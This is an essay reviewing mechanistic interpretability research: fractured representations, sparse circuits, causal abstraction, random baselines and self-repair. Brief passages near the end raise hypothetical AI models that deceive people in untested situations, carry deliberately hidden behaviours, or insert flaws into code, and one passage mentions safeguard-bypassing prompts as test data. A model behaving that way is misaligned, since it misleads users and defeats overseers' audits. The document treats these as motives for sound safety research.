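A network that is fractured but factored can still be separated into parts, although it has more parts than necessary. Entanglement is the bigger obstacle to separating them, because nobody can describe one part of an entangled network without describing the others.

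The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained towards one fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tend to be fractured and entangled inside. Kumar and colleagues expect other methods with a fixed objective to have the same result, though they do not claim that gradient descent must produce it. They say only that large models may be fractured and entangled, and they accept that newer designs may already reduce the problem. They expect it to do the most harm where training data are sparse, such as at the frontiers of science, because a model with a fractured concept may not apply it to unfamiliar cases.

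### From a skull to a language model

Their evidence about large models consists mostly of odd failures. When asked to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. This suggests that the model did not use one adding procedure for everything, though three trials of one wording are weak evidence.

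GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model may have separate procedures that all work, just as the trained network's skull looks perfect. That is possible, but it means that a model's failures support the hypothesis and its successes don't weaken it, so behaviour alone can't settle the question.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on how large models are organised inside contradictory. They see the orderly curves that models form for days of the week and character counts as signs of good organisation. Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responds to several languages and to pictures, is an example of a unified concept. On the other side, Sheppard and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They also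 cite the two paths that Claude uses to add 36 and 59, but one path finds the rough size and the other finds the last digit, so the paths look more like two parts of one calculation than a duplicated concept.

The choice of pictures also favours the hypothesis. Each target image was the output of an orderly network, so an orderly solution had to exist, and the people who chose the images probably liked symmetry. There may be no equally orderly network that can predict all human writing. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, also trained networks on images from outside Picbreeder. They found symmetric, meaningful neurons for some single objects, but much less order for scenes with several objects or busy backgrounds.

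### An objective that ignores the inside

The two skull networks differ in several ways besides whether they were trained by gradient descent. One started small and grew as people chose which images to develop further, and it produced many other images before the skull. The other had a fixed size and was trained towards a fixed target. Later experiments have begun to separate the effects of these differences.

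Ordinary training measures only the output, so it can't distinguish between two networks that output the same image of a skull. Neither can a bias towards simple functions, because both networks compute the same function. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues on theoretical grounds that minimising prediction error systematically produces fractured and entangled representations, because many internal arrangements fit the same observations. But if the objective favours neither order nor disorder, it doesn't explain why training ends in disorder. Perhaps disorderly solutions are more common, or easier to reach in small steps.

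The path to a solution may matter more than the training algorithm. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, who used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to evolve networks toward fixed target images from Picbreeder, without people selecting images at each step. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the original networks. Evolution alone therefore doesn't guarantee a compact network, although size is only an indirect measure of order.

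Nobody has yet shown whether people's taste was essential. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which AI models choose the images, but it was designed to recreate the conditions of the original, not the quality of the representations.

### The wiring and the depth

Do and colleagues kept the Picbreeder network's wiring, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, the network developed partly orderly neurons, many of them symmetric. Kumar and colleagues had also tried training with the original wiring, but all three runs got stuck before reproducing the skull. The right wiring therefore helps but is not enough on its own.

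Do and colleagues also tried to find good wiring without a Picbreeder network to copy. They trained a full network, then repeatedly removed neurons whose pictures closely resembled another neuron's in the same layer and retrained what was left. In one case this cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left much clearer pictures. To measure order, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the image still showed, for example, a skull. Their method scored above zero on all three Picbreeder images, while three standard pruning methods scored zero on all of them with networks of the same size. However, a weight that hardly affects the image also passes this test, which is a weakness of the score.

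Depth mattered as well. The score peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed from image to image, and fell quickly on either side. Do and colleagues explain this by estimating what share of all successful weight settings is orderly. For a target built from P parts, in a network with L layers of W neurons, their upper limit is

W! / [(W − P)! × W^(P(L−1))].

With two parts and three layers, the limit is 0.9 per cent for layers of 10 neurons and about 0.01 per cent for layers of 100. They conclude that making networks larger tends to make them more fractured. However, their definition counts a connection as absent only if its weight is exactly zero, which almost never happens by chance, so the calculation hardly applies to networks whose unneeded weights are merely tiny. The conclusion also fits poorly with Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1, whose neurons remained readable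 across a 300-fold range of sizes.

Kumar and colleagues point out that a mixture-of-experts design could keep unrelated functions apart but could also make several experts learn the same thing separately. They did not test either possibility.

### Too little data, or too complicated a world

With few examples of a topic, many different functions fit the data. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that this could explain the mixed evidence from language models: the models may be orderly on well-covered topics and fractured on rare ones. Kumar and colleagues similarly wonder whether a network that had to draw trillions of skulls would eventually learn that skulls are symmetric.

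In the closest existing experiment, more data did not make the network's internal structure more orderly. Do and colleagues trained one network to draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and it lost the order that networks for single images had shown. But these three images have less in common than a thousand skulls would, so this was a hard test of the idea that more data helps.

The data that researchers use to test a network, rather than to train it, can also affect how orderly the network looks. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post from November, asks which texts Goodfire used to conclude that neurons are readable. It proposes repeating the tests on gibberish, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. If explanations work only on familiar text, they will be least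 reliable in the unusual situations that safety researchers worry about.

The disorder could also come from the complexity of the world. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, argues that any system able to predict human writing as well as GPT-4 would be hard to understand, whatever its design, because it would have to represent nearly everything people write about. One commenter replied that brains deal with the same complicated world and still have recognisable modules, which do much the same job in different people and species.

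Both skull networks draw the same image, so the complexity of the world can't fully explain how a network is organised inside. That complexity may still set a minimum length for any full description of a language model, and poor organisation may add to it. Another commenter objected that if interpretability succeeds, it will translate networks into a simpler form, so perhaps people could have built that form directly. The essay's author replied that a simpler form can exist but be practically impossible to find without first training a network. The skull example illustrates a related problem, since an orderly solution existed but gradient descent did not find it.

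### Rewarding regular neurons

If the objective ignores the inside of the network, developers can add a term that doesn't. Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original comparison, trained a second network to compress the first one's activity and rebuild it. The first network then had to minimise

task error + λ × rebuilding error,

where λ sets how much the second term counts. In one version, the compressor has to squeeze a neuron's whole 65,536-point picture into two numbers, along with a label for the neuron's layer and type. A regular pattern survives this much better than a patchwork. The compressor learns only from the activity it already rebuilds best, because otherwise it would adapt to the disorder instead of discouraging it.

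Networks trained this way drew the butterfly with more symmetric neurons, although the results varied with the random start and the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate. So gradient descent can find more orderly solutions without people choosing the steps.

The team then tested whether this helps learning, using division modulo 97. Small transformers often memorise the training examples of such a task long before they can solve new ones. With ordinary weight decay, the median network took 98,000 steps to reach 99 per cent accuracy on new problems. Adding the compressor to its attention cut the median to 8,000 steps, and all eight runs succeeded. Each step takes more computing with the compressor, so the reduction in time is smaller.

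Any narrow channel might produce some of the improvement, since in one version even a compressor with fixed random weights cut the median to 33,000 steps. Modular division follows one rule without exceptions, so rewarding regularity should help more with it than with language.

### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron therefore has very few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

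The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

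The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small parts) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two opening brackets would give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which suggests that they use a similar method.

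Small circuits are better evidence that a network is factored than that it is unified. The team found the circuit for each task separately, so a model with separate bracket counters for lists and function calls could score as well as a model that used one counter for both.

### The cost of sparse models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. In a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same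 limit.

Even the sparse models are not fully interpretable, because some of their neurons still serve several functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

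Sparse models might also help people understand existing ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activity at each layer. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit for the colon at the end of a line of code had a weaker effect.

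Another option is to make a finished model's attention sparse through further training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that the sparse model's circuits overlap only partly with the original's, though by more than chance. That is fine for a developer who plans to use the sparse model, but it makes the new circuits an unreliable guide to the original model.

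The 2026 forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates OpenAI's main results on sparse models but presents evidence that the small circuits taken from these models do not match the computations of the full models.

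## How can a convincing decomposition turn out to be wrong?

A small, readable circuit can still misdescribe the network it came from, as the replication of OpenAI's sparse models suggests. A decomposition has to pass three tests before it counts as true of a network. It has to predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find it, and how the network's behaviour changes when someone changes one of the parts. It also has to be shorter than the network, because a full copy of the weights would pass the first two tests without explaining anything.

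### Swapping an intermediate sum

Causal abstraction makes the test on parts exact. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable always has the same effect as changing that part. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b, stores the result at a certain location, and then adds c.

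To test it, researchers run the algorithm on 1, 2, 3, which normally gives 6, but replace the intermediate sum with the one from 4, 5, 6. The result is 9 + 3 = 12. They then make the same swap in the network by copying the activity at that location from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3. If the location holds a + b, the network should also output 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

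One matching swap doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because a different computation can produce the same output. If the network computed a + (b + c) and stored b + c at that location, the copied value would be 11, and the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. With 4, 5, 9 as the second input, the output would be 12 under the original hypothesis but 15 under this one. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs, though researchers usually test a sample.

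They also used the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT model that was right 88 per cent of the time partly matched a tree-shaped logical algorithm, while an LSTM that was right 46 per cent of the time did not.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 positive results.

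*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures in neural network research, where the equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights. In one experiment, researchers trained linear probes on BERT's activity to tell positive from negative film reviews, then did the same with 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies.

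BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. But even a random network gives the word "awful" its own pattern of activity, and a probe can learn from the reviews that this pattern signals a negative one. Much of the probe's success therefore comes from the text and the probe's own training. If we compare its accuracy only with random guessing, we wrongly credit BERT with that success.

The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones. If b out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

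p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

A comparison with 20 random networks can give a p-value as low as 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the check can take little compute. Some findings pass it. In Pythia-160M, a probe could partly predict the coordinates of places from the word vectors alone, with an R² of about 0.45. Passing these vectors through random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38, and the trained model's final layers scored clearly higher than that. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much of the information was already in the word vectors.

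Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained them on Pythia models and on randomised copies in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A language model then described each feature and was scored on how well it could use the description to pick out tokens that activate the feature. In the larger models, the scores were about as high for random networks as for trained ones. They fell to near chance when the team gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the features depended on each token having a consistent pattern.

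Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. The automatic score did not reflect this difference because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe accurately. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are, as well as using random baselines.

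### Many circuits for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in total.

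They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for ways to map each one onto parts of the network that passed every swap test. Both algorithms had mappings that passed, 159 in total. Statisticians call a problem like this non-identifiable because the evidence fits more than one answer.

XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has very few cases to get right. When the team trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But increasing the network's size from two to five neurons per layer raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. A language model has far more behaviour to explain, but also far more parts from which to build rival explanations, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

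A minimal example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how rival circuits arise. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. To separate them, a researcher has to force a node to a value that the input would not give it:

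| Experiment | Network's output | Predicted by A alone | Predicted by B alone | Predicted by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, nothing forced | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network every time. Researchers should state the rival explanations and look for an experiment that would distinguish them, as Yang and colleagues did with their word puzzles. If no experiment does, researchers should report all the explanations. This matters because a developer who found only circuit A and removed it would leave the behaviour intact.

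### When another part takes over

Removing A from that network changes nothing, so an ablation test would wrongly suggest that A does nothing. In language models, the remaining parts can also change what they do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect for single attention heads. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the right token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair.

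Part of this repair happens without a backup mechanism, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the output. Removing the head usually makes the stream a little smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. If removing the head lowers the right token's score from 10 to 9.5, enlarging that by 2 per cent brings it back up to 9.69, and the measured loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. In other cases, neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output stop doing so when the head is removed.

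Rescaling is compatible with Simon's near-decomposability because it depends only on an aggregate, the size of the stream. Neurons that react to a particular head are harder to reconcile with near-decomposability.

The amount of repair varies widely from token to token and sometimes exceeds the head's original effect, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed multiplier. They can measure a head's direct effect as well as the result of ablating it, or hold later parts at their original values during the ablation. They can also look for the backup heads. The first known case was in GPT-2 small, where three heads copy the right name to the end of sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to". When researchers ablate these three, later heads take over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measures each later head's share of the repair as the change in its contribution divided by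 the total change.

### When the mapping does the work

To test an algorithm by swapping, researchers need a mapping between its variables and the network's activity. Matching each variable to its own set of neurons is often too strict, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a search for a rotation of the activity that lets variables correspond to directions. Some variables seem to lie along curves, so it would be natural to allow curved mappings too.

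Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this can make the test worthless. With no limit on the mapping, almost any algorithm for a task passes the swap test on almost any network that performs the task. The main condition is that no layer loses information, so every input produces a different pattern of activity. Every possible answer must also be reachable from each layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables.

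Under these conditions, the mapping can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activity and calculates the algorithm's variable itself. After a swap, it writes in whatever activity will make the network give the required answer, so every swap succeeds regardless of the steps the network normally takes.

The experiments included networks that could not do the task, which the theorem did not cover. For sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with a single variable recording whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible enough mapping, swaps succeeded 100 per cent of the time in language models with random weights.

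Two checks revealed the problem with these mappings. Their accuracy fell sharply when the test sentences used names they had not been trained on. And when the team allowed only linear mappings, accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability. But researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss variables that lie on curves, while those who allow any kind of mapping can find almost any algorithm they look for.

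Even a linear mapping can support a decomposition that the network doesn't use. Suppose one layer holds a, b and c, and the next adds all three at once. One rotation of the activity gives a direction for a + b, and another gives a direction for b + c. Swaps along both directions have the predicted effects, so the network appears to compute both (a + b) + c and a + (b + c), although it does the addition in one step.

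Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard think a network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping gives someone control over the network, but that a good explanation should also predict new behaviour.

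Their example is a child who sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the two results, we would expect the same method to work with arrows. A mapping that acts as a lookup table for the original pictures gives us no reason to expect success with arrows.

### Does one decomposition have to be the right one?

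A lookup table is also a poor explanation because it needs an entry for every input. By the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, as Freeborn (2026) states it in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a pattern is real only if some description is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts the data much better than chance. Freeborn applies the test to what networks understand about the world, but we can also apply it to what researchers say about networks.

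A pattern can be real even though it has exceptions. Suppose 10,000 yes-or-no values alternate except for 100 errors in random places. The rule that they alternate is right 99 per cent of the time. Listing every value takes 10,000 bits. Stating the rule takes very few bits, and locating each error takes about 14, so the rule and its exceptions together take only about 1,400 bits.

A fair measure of a network's description length has to count the parts, the mapping and any remaining errors. By this standard, the main VPD decomposition may not shorten the description of the whole network, since it contains roughly as many numbers as the matrices it replaces and predicts text less well. The 12-node circuit for quotation marks is much shorter to describe than the model it came from, but it covers only one task.

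More than one description of a system can pass Dennett's test. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a cash register. "It adds" and "it adds in binary" can both be true, because they describe the machine at different levels. But "it adds in binary" conflicts with "it adds in decimal", because the two predict different internal states.

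Two descriptions at the same level could also be equally good. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. If two decompositions predicted the same effects for every possible intervention on a network, a developer could safely use either. Circuits A and B predict different effects for some interventions, so using the wrong one could do harm.

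### How much understanding to aim for

Some researchers, including Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, still want to reverse-engineer networks completely. A partial account might describe a mechanism for giving honest answers, but only a nearly complete one could rule out another mechanism for deceiving people in untested situations. This goal doesn't strictly require a unique decomposition, since any complete account that correctly predicted the effects of interventions would be enough. But identifying the network's one true algorithm requires evidence that rules out the alternatives.

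Neel Nanda used to share the goal of understanding models completely. In 2025 he and his team at Google DeepMind turned to partial understanding that helps with particular safety problems, after finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The case for this change is that practical tasks show whether a method works. A method that helps an auditor find a behaviour someone deliberately hid in a model is useful even if most of the model remains unexplained. It can also supplement other safeguards without being reliable enough to replace them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similarly practical view, but adds that tests of usefulness need baselines too.

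Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that researchers should start from neurons and circuits. In a May 2025 essay written with Laura Hiscott, he argued that a model that holds a huge amount of information probably has no mechanistic explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists, after all, forecast storms from pressure and temperature without tracking individual molecules. Hendrycks favours representation engineering, a top-down approach that looks for patterns of activity representing whole concepts, such as honesty, and tries to control them directly.

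This approach could work even if a network's details are too messy to understand. But pressure is a useful summary of a gas because the motions of individual molecules average out, and the effects of individual neurons may not. In a coding model, a few unusual neurons might determine whether it inserts a flaw, and a summary of the model's overall honesty could miss them.
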